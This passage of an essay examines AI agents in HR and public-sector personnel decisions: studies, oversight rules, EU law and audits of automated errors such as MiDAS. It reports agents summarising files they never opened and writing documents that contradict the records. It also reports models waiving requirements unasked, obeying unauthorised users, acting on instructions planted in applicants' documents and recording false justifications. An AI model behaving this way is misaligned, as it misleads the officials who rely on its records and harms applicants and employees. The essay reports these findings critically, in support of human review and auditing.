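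An AI agent can break a rule because it lacks relevant information. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) opens with an example in which a manager asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer, and the agent shares all three files in it. Whether that breaks company policy depends on facts about the organisation that the agent can't see. A stronger model would make the same mistake, because nothing it can see indicates a problem.

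### Ranking the same households twice

A rigid agent at least treats similar cases alike. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could rank homeless households by need, a job related to the caseworkers' placements in St. Louis that Pokharel and colleagues had studied earlier. The models used real questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. Because the data were confidential, the researchers used two small models that they could run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters.

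Models rank long lists badly, so the researchers asked each model which of two households should get the scarcer service. They did this for about 40 percent of all possible pairs, which is roughly 97,000 comparisons for the families alone, and computed a ranking from the answers. They then ran the whole procedure a second time with each model.

The correlation between the two rankings would be 1 if their order were identical and about 0 if the orders were unrelated. For Llama, it was 0.25 for single adults, 0.13 for families and 0.20 for young people. For DeepSeek, it was 0.48, 0.28 and 0.03 for the same groups. A family near the top of the first list could easily be near the bottom of the second, with no change in its answers. Neither model's rankings agreed much with the scoring systems St. Louis used. The rankings also predicted caseworkers' actual allocations no better than those scores,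 which were poor predictors for families and young people.

These were weak models even in 2025, so the figures are little evidence of what a good model would do now. The same researchers also tested eight others, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, ten times on each of ten published pairs of households. Those models usually made the same choice when given the same pair again. Across pairs, they switched between favouring the household in greater need and the one more likely to stay housed, as members of the public had done in an earlier experiment.

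Later evidence suggests that inconsistency has not gone away. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) on résumé screening: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. For each of 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon, they had GPT-5.6 write a résumé that met every requirement. They then made 14 variants of each résumé by removing required qualifications or adding desirable ones. Fifteen experts checked that the variants were better or worse as intended. Each model judged each of the 210 résumés 20 times.

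When the models compared two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often if they read it second. The effect was so large for Nemotron and DeepSeek that they were more likely to choose the weaker résumé than the stronger one if the weaker one came second. An employer can catch this systematic error by showing the models each pair in both orders.

The scores also varied with applicants' names. GPT-OSS-120B scored the same IT résumé at 55 under one surname and 78 under another. Roy and colleagues found no significant difference between caste categories overall, so the variation looks like scattered error rather than consistent prejudice, but the applicant who scored 55 would still lose the interview.

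### Reading the file and doing nothing

An agent can also leave a case undecided. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models the working files of four invented public services: a city's participatory budget, hospital ward planning, a college course catalogue and waterway monitoring. Each set contained matters that needed a decision, such as a pending review or a gap in the data, and the researchers could check the right answer against the records. An agent could list, read and write files, run code, or stop.

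The test consisted of 2,400 runs, each using one of four instructions. Three of the instructions left the agent free to decide what to do, for example "Do what you want." Given these, agents read the records in 96.9 percent of runs but produced something, or set themselves a task, in only 18.7 percent. The fourth instruction asked for a short summary of the files. Given this one, agents produced something in 86 percent of runs but read the records in only half, so many summarised files they had never opened.

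An HR department would not normally tell an agent to do what it wants, so the researchers ran another 600 trials with a more realistic instruction: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the ten models behaved almost as before. In 59 percent of runs they named at least one matter that needed a decision, and in 3.1 percent they did some work on one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, working on a pending matter in 87 percent of its runs. In 35 percent it wrote a document that contradicted the records, for instance by giving the wrong budget figure. The other models in these trials wrote no contradictory documents, but hardly any of them worked on the matter.

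The test design caused some of the inaction, because the agents had no way to ask a question. In about a third of the open-ended runs, they wrote that they needed an instruction. With a message tool, many might have asked for one, which would often have been the right response. Most of the models were also small or old. Agents now regularly finish long software tasks, so a strong model with a clear assignment probably wouldn't be as inactive. The wrong figures from the one fairly strong model are more worrying, because they appear in finished documents that a busy officer might use without checking.

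Inaction can decide a personnel case, because many processes have a default outcome. The technician goes on pay step 1 unless somebody accepts her proof, and a US federal probationer loses the job unless somebody certifies their continued employment. If an agent reads the technician's letter, notes that it raises a question and stops, it has in effect decided against her, and no record shows a refusal. The employer can change the default, for example by holding her pay step open until an officer has closed the case.

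A European university used this test to help choose an admissions assistant. It picked Mistral Small, one of the least active models, because the model had written no false or empty documents. That criterion is sensible for an assistant that answers students' questions, but for an agent that has to notice late proofs, it would reward a model for doing nothing about them.

### Interpreting evidence and waiving a requirement

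Roy and colleagues based their study on the difference between interpreting a requirement, which an employer may well delegate to a model, and waiving it, which usually requires someone with the authority to do so.

The models sometimes waived requirements without being asked to. MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer's complete résumé an average score of 72 out of 100, and 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications. But when asked only whether to shortlist the applicant, it recommended shortlisting both versions every time. When the researchers gave the models a checklist, MiniMax-M3 identified only 26 percent of the missing requirements, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified 87 percent.

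This is the opposite of the rigidity that DiSorbo and colleagues found, but the models and the question were different. In a case about $151, the model has to decide whether to break a single rule. A résumé gives a general impression of a good candidate, which makes a missing requirement easy to overlook. An employer therefore can't assume that an agent that was strict in one test will be strict in others. The same agent might refuse the technician's proof for being four days late and credit her with "relevant experience" that she doesn't have.

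Roy and colleagues then tested whether the models enforced limits on who could change a decision. In their system, an ordinary recruiter could ask for an assessment, but only designated administrators could approve an exception. When the models' instructions included the hiring rule but not who could change it, the models complied with about 65 percent of requests from unauthorised users. Listing each user's permissions reduced this to about 6 percent, and also marking which text came from the user reduced it to about 1 percent. Three of the four models still carried out every request from an authorised administrator.

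Telling the models that nobody could change anything also reduced unauthorised changes to about 6 percent. But that instruction would stop legitimate exceptions too, so a public employer that adopted it would risk fettering its officers' discretion.

A model usually, but not always, follows permissions written into its instructions. One model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, kept acting on instructions inside applicants' documents even after the researchers had marked those documents as outside material. Roy and colleagues therefore want the surrounding software to verify who the user is and enforce permissions for important actions.

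The reasons a model gave were least reliable where somebody had improperly influenced it. In 93 comparisons the model's decision changed in the direction the unauthorised person wanted, and all 93 justifications had a new fault. In the other 2,098 the decision did not change, and only 8 justifications had a new fault. In one example the model changed its decision from "reject" to "shortlist" and its finding on the requirement from "not met" to "met", though the résumé was the same, so anybody reading the record would think the applicant had the qualification.

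Even a proper waiver needs an accurate record. If an officer accepts the technician's proof, the file should show that it arrived on day 34 and that she accepted it for good cause. If the agent instead recorded the requirement as met, the outcome would be the same, but the city could no longer count its waivers or see whether it granted them evenly.

### Guards and judgment

An employer can deal with an agent that applies rules badly either by narrowing what the agent may do or by relying on a model whose developer has tried to teach it good judgment.

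In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) used GPT-5.4 to turn written customer-service policies into a workflow that shows which steps must come before others. While an agent deals with a customer, a second model tracks the case's progress and gives the agent the remaining steps. If the agent tries to change an account too early, the system blocks the first attempt.

They tested it on simulated airline, retail and telecoms customers, and counted a task as reliable only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time would meet this standard only about 41 percent of the time. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, average reliability rose from 0.42 to 0.62. Nearly all of the gain outside the airline tasks came from telecoms, where reliability rose from 0.19 to 0.61. The telecoms rules prescribe long sequences of diagnosis and repair. In retail the gain was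 too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved on the airline tasks.

Without the second model, giving the agent the workflow to read helped little and made it worse at the retail tasks. This suggests that employers may not be able to control an agent just by pasting a procedure into its instructions.

The policy determines the right answer to every task in this test, so the gains are for rule-bound work. Kang and colleagues also warn that a generated workflow can copy errors from the policy or add restrictions that the policy doesn't contain. If a workflow turned the city's "may accept late proof" into "late: refuse", the agent would apply the wrong rule more reliably, like the software that cancelled Australian benefits.

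Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which it uses to train its Claude models, takes the second approach. It replaced an earlier list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some cases where the stakes are especially high. An explanation can guide a model in situations no rule covers, which is also the usual argument for giving officials discretion. The GPT-4o results on explained answers give this idea some support.

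Firm rules are easier to test than explained judgment. *BMMS* (2026) measured how often models broke the firm rules in their own developers' documents. Claude Haiku broke none in 88 tests and Claude Sonnet broke 3 in 87, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o broke 58 in 160. These counts don't show how well the models judge cases that the firm rules leave open. A developer's document also doesn't give a model legal authority to decide such cases for a public employer.

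The approaches suit different steps of the technician's case. A workflow can make the agent check the date, open the attachment and write to the technician before it changes her pay. When the proof is late and she has given any reason, the workflow should send the file to an officer, because the pay rules leave the officer to decide what counts as "good cause". The agent then needs judgment only to recognise a reason in an ordinary letter, which may never use that word. It should send too many files rather than too few, because an officer can deal with a weak excuse in a minute.

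### Benchmarks that leave out public work

A manager choosing an agent is more likely to see its benchmark scores than any of these studies. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) checked whether such scores could help a public body. Their criteria, drawn from research on public administration, are that a benchmark should test connected steps of a process, use realistic tasks, cover work specific to the public sector, and report cost and fairness as well as success.

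One review used a language model to sort more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks and checked its labels against the reviewers' own on a sample of 54. No benchmark met all the review's criteria. About 21 percent of the papers reported cost, 1.9 percent reported fairness, and just one paper reported both. Only eight benchmarks tested connected processes specific to the public sector, in areas such as courts, climate finance, logistics and security.

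When labeling the benchmarks, the model agreed poorly with the researchers on whether a benchmark tested a connected process. It also found fewer public-sector benchmarks in the sample than they did, so there may be more than eight of these. The main result is more reliable because a benchmark must report both cost and fairness to meet every criterion, and almost none do.

A benchmark could satisfy all the criteria and still contain only tasks with one correct answer, as the customer-service tests do. It would then measure how well an agent applies rules, but not how it uses the discretion that a word like "may" gives it.

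An employer can write its own test cases instead. Kozachek and Srivastava estimate that running one model through one of their scenarios 60 times costs about $3. Most of the expense would be the time HR officers spend agreeing beforehand on which late proofs deserve a second look.

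## How personnel AI is deployed and what the rules ask of reviewers

Employers already use AI in many personnel processes, without waiting for tests that cover discretion. Nearly all the public evidence concerns hiring, and most of the systems it describes advise a person or gather information for one. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a survey experiment with people recruited online, 74.9 percent of participants said AI had evaluated them before, and another 12.6 percent weren't sure. Applicants seldom learn how an employer handled their applications, so these answers are only a rough guide to how common AI evaluation is.

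### Systems that advise and agents that act

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) sorts recruitment systems by what employers let them do. Some are allowed only to observe, while others can recommend a candidate, prepare an action such as a draft message, or carry the action out. Under the paper's definition, a program that only scores résumés isn't an agent, even if its vendor calls it one.

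Zhao and Wei coded 40 representative works on recruitment AI. None established that a system could safely make final employment decisions by itself, and none tested usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together. They chose the works to trace how the field developed, not to cover all of it, so better evidence may exist elsewhere. But an employer that lets an agent reject applicants on its own can't cite these works as support.

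Vendors supply many of the figures on adoption. HireVue had its hiring platform in eight of the ten largest US federal agencies by September 2025, according to the trade site HRTech Edge, but that figure doesn't show how many applicants used the platform or what managers did with the results. CodeSignal, which sells online skills tests, reports that about 80 percent of the candidates who passed its test for one federal programme also passed a screening interview, and that about 55 percent of those passed a technical interview. This means about 44 percent of the candidates who passed the test passed both interviews. Without the same figure for candidates who failed the test, these results don't show how much the test helped.

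Less is public about what happens after hiring. IBM has said that its AskHR assistant, which answers employees' questions and completes simple transactions, handles 94 percent of routine HR requests, though some of those requests may have ended because the employee gave up. For onboarding, pay, appraisal and dismissal, the well-documented cases mostly involve older software, such as Canada's Phoenix payroll system and the software that scored Houston's teachers. OPM, the US government's personnel office, plans to add AI features to its appraisal system and hiring tools.

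### An experiment with AI interviewers

The best field evidence on AI agents in personnel work comes from job interviews. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a group that could choose between them.

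The recruiters and the agent followed the same interview guide, which had up to 14 topics and room for follow-up questions. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed each applicant's interview and test scores and decided whether to make an offer, so the experiment automated only the collection of information.

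Applicants assigned to a human interviewer received offers 8.70 percent of the time, compared with 9.73 percent for those assigned to the agent. The agent's applicants were also 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to be in it a month later. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the agent to conduct worse interviews, and 48 percent had expected worse retention.

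Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the agent were 6 percent more likely to start and 6 percent more likely to be employed after a month. This suggests that they turned up more often and, once there, left at about the usual rate. If recruiters had simply become more lenient, the extra hires should have dropped out more often. A revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the productivity of hires did not decline.

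Jabarian and Henkel attribute the difference to the agent's consistency. Its interviews covered more topics on average and drew out more of the kinds of answers that predicted offers when recruiters did the interviewing. But the recruiter who held an interview also judged it, while the recruiters who judged the agent's interviews had not taken part in them. Some of the difference could therefore come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which a firm could also do with two people.

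About 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7 percent of the agent's interviews. When applicants could choose, 78 percent chose the agent, perhaps partly because it could call them at any hour. The agent called applicants who didn't choose in time, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted, which is hardly a neutral way to ask. In a survey that 14 percent of the invited applicants completed, 3.3 percent of the agent's applicants reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0 percent of the recruiters' applicants, but these percentages are based on a few dozen people.

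PSG supplied the data and had no part in the analysis. Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as the firm's chief AI economist after the study ended.

### What recruiters did with the agent's interviews

When deciding on offers, recruiters gave less weight to interviews conducted by the AI agent than to their own. Among applicants who came to the firm's offices, where recruiters had to log their scores, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 9 percentage points when the recruiter had conducted the interview and by about 4 points when the agent had. When the agent had conducted it, recruiters also relied more on the language test.

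They also scored the agent's interviews higher, averaging 2.01 on a three-point scale compared with 1.90 for their own. The whole difference came from fewer scores of 1 and more scores of 2. The agent gave these recruiters no score or recommendation to approve, so there was no AI judgment for them to defer to out of automation bias. They formed their own view and put less trust in the interview as evidence.

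Offer rates varied widely between recruiters even though the interviews were standardized. Recruiters who made many offers after human interviews also made many after the AI agent's interviews. Differences between regions and jobs explain some of this variation, but an applicant's chances probably still depended on which recruiter reviewed the application.

Recruiters took about twice as long to review the agent's interviews as their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Interviews happened sooner, but applicants then waited for evaluation instead of scheduling. An employer that buys such an agent to save staff time will be tempted to shorten the review, for example by giving recruiters a summary instead of the recording. The experiment offers no evidence that its results would hold under a shorter review. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat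 Humans at Recruiting?* reports that Jabarian himself thinks today's voice agents best suit high-volume, structured roles. There is little reason to expect the same results in hiring a records technician, and even less in a probation meeting, where the manager already knows the employee and has to decide how to weigh a bad year.

### The US government's principal-basis test

On 27 August 2026, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, sent federal agencies a memo urging them to adopt AI throughout hiring. The memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), interprets an April 2025 policy from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Under that policy, an AI use is "high-impact" if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including a person's access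 to employment.

OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when used for most personnel decisions: pre-employment screening, hiring, pay, promotion, reasonable accommodation, performance management, discipline and dismissal. An agency can rebut the presumption by documenting facts that show the AI output is not a principal basis for the decision and having an official notify its chief AI officer in writing. Otherwise the agency must obtain a waiver or follow minimum practices, which include testing before launch, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, user training, and timely human review for anyone the system harms.

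To determine whether an AI output was a "principal basis" for a decision, the agency has to identify what in fact justified that decision. Kupor calls this inquiry "functional, not formal". If an official reviewed the evidence, checked the reasoning and reached her own conclusion, her judgment justified the decision and the AI output only informed it. If she approved the output without doing that, the output is a principal basis even though her name is on the form.

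Suppose a federal job requires a year of experience in managing records, and an AI tool reports that an applicant has none. One official copies "no records experience" into the file. Another opens the résumé and finds two years in a hospital archive, listed under voluntary work. She decides that the work was too basic to qualify and writes down why. Both officials reject the applicant and sign the decision. Only the second official has a justification that doesn't come from the tool, and her decision would pass the test even though she agreed with the tool.

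The table gives the conditions for the uses that affect applicants most directly.

| What the AI does | The official's judgment justifies the decision if | The AI output is a principal basis if |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises résumés against minimum qualifications | She reviews the whole application as well as the summary, and bases her reasons on the application | She ratifies the output without reviewing the record |
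| Proposes whom to reject or refer | Her reasons cite the application and the job's requirements, and the file records her own conclusion | Her reasons repeat the tool's reasons |
| Scores or ranks applicants | She can trace each score to the agency's approved scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and confirms that the plan yields that score | Nobody can trace the score, or the AI is the only scorer and leaves no basis that she can review |
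| Checks the file before a final offer | She verifies against the source documents any warning that could remove the applicant | The output influences the applicant's rank, rating or eligibility |

A résumé-screening tool must also point to the specific documents behind each finding, and the official must be able to open them. The agency must sample enough cases to justify relying on the tool. Kupor asks for particular attention to findings that would remove an applicant, and Australia's Merit Protection Commissioner urges similar care with AI-based rejections.

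These conditions protect individual judgment much as the English rule against fettering does. But a finding that AI was a principal basis for a decision doesn't make the decision unlawful. Kupor reminds agencies that the "high-impact" label is not a prohibition. An agency can keep using the tool if it follows the minimum practices. His memo also gives applicants no rights they can enforce in court.

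Two gaps matter for discretion. OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows human-written rules. The policy would therefore not cover the invented city's date-comparing program if a federal agency ran it, even though no one could consider an excuse under that program. Kupor's examples stop at the job offer, so an agency that wants an AI agent to draft probation decisions faces the same presumption but has no worked example to follow.

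### Faster hiring and full reading

OPM's argument for the memo is mostly about speed. Federal agencies take 87 days on average to hire someone, against a target of 80, according to OPM's chief information officer, Starr, in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. In March, Business of Government (2026) put the figure at around 101 days, counted from an applicant's first expression of interest to the first day of work. Starr argues that agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. He blames incentives, because an HR employee who tries something new risks being accused of misusing AI, while other people benefit from the faster process. Delay also hurts people such as the applicant who takes another job and the manager with an empty post.

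Starr is right about the incentives, and the memo probably helps by telling HR staff what an acceptable use looks like. But the conditions limit how much time agencies can save. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and an official needs ten minutes to read each application, or 67 hours in total. If an AI tool marks the relevant lines and cuts the reading time to four minutes each, she needs 27 hours. If she reads only the 40 applications that the tool recommends, she needs less than three hours, but she rejects the other 360 people based on the tool's output alone, which would make that output a principal basis for the rejections.

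So the largest savings come from the practice that is high-impact under Kupor's test, and a manager under pressure to hire in 80 days has a reason to gradually adopt it. That shift would be hard to detect afterwards. Kupor wants officials to be able to reach the same result from the source documents alone, but a file can't show what an official would have decided without the summary. In experiments, reviewers who had little information besides the recommendation mostly followed it.

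### Agencies classify their own uses

Each agency decides whether its officials' review is good enough to take a tool out of the high-impact category. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who welcomes the clearer instructions but worries about their effect. He says agencies have often concluded that a tool is not high-impact if it doesn't make the decision directly. A tool that assesses and summarises candidates can strongly influence who gets the job without being subject to the safeguards.

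Kupor's wording is stricter than the practice Anex-Ries describes, because having a human decision-maker is not enough to rebut the presumption. Anex-Ries's concern is stronger as a point about evidence. An agency avoids the duty to test a system by stating that its officials review the output independently, but testing is how it would find out whether they do. The agency may believe its statement and still be wrong, as the Australian officials who unlawfully cancelled benefits were when they believed their process followed the law.

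Some checks remain. OMB can ask for an agency's determinations, and the chief AI officer can reverse them. Agencies must also publish summaries, which lets outsiders compare the stated workflow with what applicants and staff report. Kupor also requires agencies to keep hiring decisions auditable and to give rejected applicants a way to seek reconsideration, even for uses that are not high-impact. OPM's model form commits the agency to reconsider its determination if audits show that the review isn't working as described. But OPM supplies much of the form's wording, so an agency could complete it without learning anything about its reviewers.

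### AI interviews for Tech Force

The government's use of AI interviewers will show how agencies apply these ideas. CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* reported in early September 2026 that the interviews would begin within days for applicants to Tech Force, a programme that brings private-sector technologists into government for two years. AI agents supplied by CodeSignal were to ask standard questions, then record and summarise the answers for hiring managers to evaluate.

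The arrangement resembles the Philippine experiment, but Tech Force recruits specialists, and the managers also get summaries. A manager who listens to the recording has her own evidence about the candidate, while one who reads only the summary has just the AI's account. If she rejects people based on the summary alone, it is hard to deny that the summary is a principal basis for her decision. OMB exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, and asks agencies to let people opt out where possible. The exemption is reasonable for learning how a tool works, but applicants in a pilot are still competing for real jobs.

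### What European law requires of the human decision-maker

European data protection law covers both public and private employers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

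Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an employer can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a human reviewer as a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data. The authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically. It must then let rejected applicants reach a human being, put their case and contest the decision.

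In 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal ruled on Uber's closure of drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that their part was not much more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated decisions. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score, as the German company SCHUFA does, is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose scores determine which applicants an employer interviews.

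Under these rulings, as under the principal-basis test, a human signature does not by itself show that a person made the decision. The consequences are heavier in Europe, because an automated decision outside the exceptions is unlawful and the person affected can go to court. But an officer who reads the file and has the power to change the result satisfies Article 22, even if they agree with a bad recommendation.

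The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers and employers. It classes AI as high-risk when employers use it to filter applications, evaluate candidates, monitor performance, or decide on promotion and dismissal. Developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its outputs, and stop it. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

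These employment rules, including the oversight duties, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in May. They now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for complying with the rules weren't ready, and the first of them appeared only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and dismisses the amendments as "more cosmetic than real", because the EU has mainly bought itself time. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, other than for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend this ban to recruitment, so an AI interviewer may not rate how nervous a candidate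 sounds.

The Act has an exemption that resembles the American one. A system on the high-risk list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. But a system that profiles people, which includes predicting their performance at work, is always high-risk. A tool that checks whether a form is complete could qualify for the exemption, while a tool that scores applicants could not, however carefully an official reads the applications afterwards. In the United States, the official's review can take the same scoring tool out of the high-impact category if the review is good enough. The European approach gives employers less room to exempt themselves by describing a review that doesn't happen, but it also gives them less credit for a good review.

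The strictest rules requiring human decisions protect people who work through digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and food-delivery apps. EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account. The platform must give written reasons, and if the worker asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks.

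The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the training and authority to override automated decisions, and bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining those staff for doing so. An HR officer who overturns many of an agent's drafts slows the process down and may annoy whoever bought the agent, so this protection could matter as much as the power to override. It doesn't help the city's records technician or the officer who handles her late proof, because the directive doesn't cover ordinary employers. Platforms must also evaluate at least every two years, with workers' representatives, how their systems' decisions affect the people who work through them. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the platform has to change the system or stop using it.

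## Which checks catch systematic errors

Somebody eventually exposed each of the errors in this table, but agencies often kept repeating them for years.

| Case | What was wrong | Checks that missed it | Who exposed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Software spread a year's pay evenly over every fortnight | Tribunal appeals, an Ombudsman's inquiry | Two people who went to court | Three years from the first bulk notices |
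| Dutch childcare benefit | Officials reclaimed whole benefits for small faults | Objections, administrative judges | The national ombudsman and journalists | Two more years after the ombudsman's findings |
| 964 Australians who lost benefits | Officers skipped a judgment the law required | Both agencies' quality checks | Outside lawyers working on something else | 17 months to notice, 27 to stop |
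| Penalty Zone fault | Software penalised people for too long | Unclear | The department's own IT staff | Over three years from discovery to repair |
| Services Australia promotions | Automated tests produced many promotions that reviewers overturned | Each review committee, working on its own | The commissioner's office, by adding up the results | About a year |
| Phoenix payroll | Tens of thousands of people got the wrong pay | The department's own monitoring | Employees, then the Auditor General | Over a year and a half to measure the scale |
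| Amazon leave pay | Software underpaid people on leave | HR and payroll staff | One worker's email to the chief executive | More than a year |

People sometimes spotted the error in their own file, but nobody could tell from one file that it was systematic. Finding that out required adding up results from many files or comparing the whole practice with the law. The table is skewed toward failures, though, because a faulty rule that a clerk noticed in its first week never became a public case.

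### Why single files hide patterns

Suppose the invented city's HR agent drafts 3,000 pay and onboarding decisions a year, and in 60 of them it wrongly refuses a proof of service that came late for a good reason. Ten officers each review a random tenth of the drafts. Each officer sees about six of these refusals among about 300 drafts, or one every two months, and could easily take each for a strict but defensible decision.

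If the city sent every late proof to the same officer, she would see more than one a week and might wonder why so many former employers had closed. Sorting the queue this way takes almost no effort, but the city would then depend on her alone to open the attachments.

An appeal brings in facts that the employee knows and a reviewer may never see. But it usually corrects only that employee's file. Officials in Australia and the Netherlands corrected the files of people who challenged decisions and went on treating everyone else as before.

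Internal quality staff review many files, but they normally compare each one with the employer's own instructions, so they miss instructions that conflict with the law.

Ombudsmen and auditors can demand records and compare a practice with the law, but they depend on what officials tell them, and officials lied to the Ombudsman about Robodebt. Most can only recommend changes. A judge can order them, but only if a claimant is willing to sue, and an agency can avoid a ruling by giving that claimant what they want. Journalists can investigate without anybody's permission, but they need people who know they have been harmed.

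### How many files to check

An auditor who draws files at random doesn't have to wait for complaints. If an error affects a share s of decisions, a random sample of n files contains at least one such error with probability

P = 1 − (1 − s)^n

In the city, 60 of the 3,000 files are wrong refusals, so s is 2 percent. A sample of 50 files has a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance. If an error affects one decision in 1,000 at a larger employer, a sample would need about 3,000 files to have the same 95 percent chance of including it.

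One wrong refusal looks like an isolated mistake, so the auditor probably needs to find at least two before she suspects a pattern. Her chance of finding two or more is 26 percent if she samples 50 files and 80 percent if she samples 150.

A reviewer can catch systematic errors much more reliably if she knows where to look. Suppose 80 proofs arrived late that year, 60 of them for a good reason and wrongly refused. If she draws only from those 80, a sample of three files will include a wrong refusal more than 98 percent of the time. But she has to suspect late proofs in advance. It therefore makes sense to draw part of the sample at random and the rest from steps where a rule is often applied to unusual cases.

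The formula counts the wrong files in the sample, whether or not the auditor recognises them. If she recognises an error with probability d, her chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − s × d)^n

If the reviewer recognises only half of the errors she sees, her chance of catching at least one in a sample of 150 files falls from 95 to 78 percent. If she checks the files against the same wrong instructions that the software follows, she will catch none of the resulting errors, even if she reads all 3,000 files.

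All of the Australian benefit cancellations were unlawful, so any sample would have consisted entirely of unlawful decisions. But the quality staff would not have detected the error, because they had misunderstood the law in the same way as the officers.

To avoid this, the city could give 30 files to an employment lawyer or to officers from another public body. These reviewers would get the pay rules and the employees' documents, but not the agent's instructions or decisions, because reviewers with little else to go on tend to copy a recommendation. The city would then compare their answers with the agent's. Outsiders can still misread the law, and for years Dutch judges shared the officials' misreading.

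### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped a faulty system after its own staff warned the director about it. In October 2013 the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which cost $47 million according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what benefit recipients had reported, and decided whether a discrepancy was fraud.

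In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a suit against agency officials and contractors in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Judge David Lawson described the steps. The software sent the claimant a questionnaire, which she had to answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. If she didn't, it recorded that she had knowingly misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers also produced a fraud finding, even if she indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, the software demanded the overpayment back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. It could then intercept her tax refunds, and after that the agency took part of her wages.

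The software sent people questionnaires about old claims, some dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology. Patti Jo Cahoo's questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014, ten months after her benefits ended. She didn't answer it, and a year later the agency charged her $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. She said she had never seen the questionnaire, but admitted to periodically deleting the agency's emails.

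Fraud requires intent, and the program had no way to establish it. As with the Robodebt penalties, it relied on people's silence instead of judging their conduct.

The state later rechecked all 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reported that staff reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone. A better-known figure, 93 percent, comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and is based on an earlier check of some of the cases. In most of the reversed cases, the people accused had still received benefits they weren't entitled to, but had not intended fraud.

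In the other 22,589 cases, the computer passed the file to an investigator for review or action. Staff reversed 44 percent of these. Investigators may have prevented many errors, or they may have received clearer cases, since nobody assigned the files at random. Either way, a 44 percent reversal rate is very poor for a process that involves a person.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), written about halfway through the review of these cases, attributes 72 percent of the reversals to wage averaging. The agency had averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that she was working in weeks when she claimed benefits. Robodebt made the same mistake by averaging over a longer period. Staff who decided fraud cases could use the same logic trees as the software, so human reviewers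 often applied the same wrong standard.

#### Who stopped it

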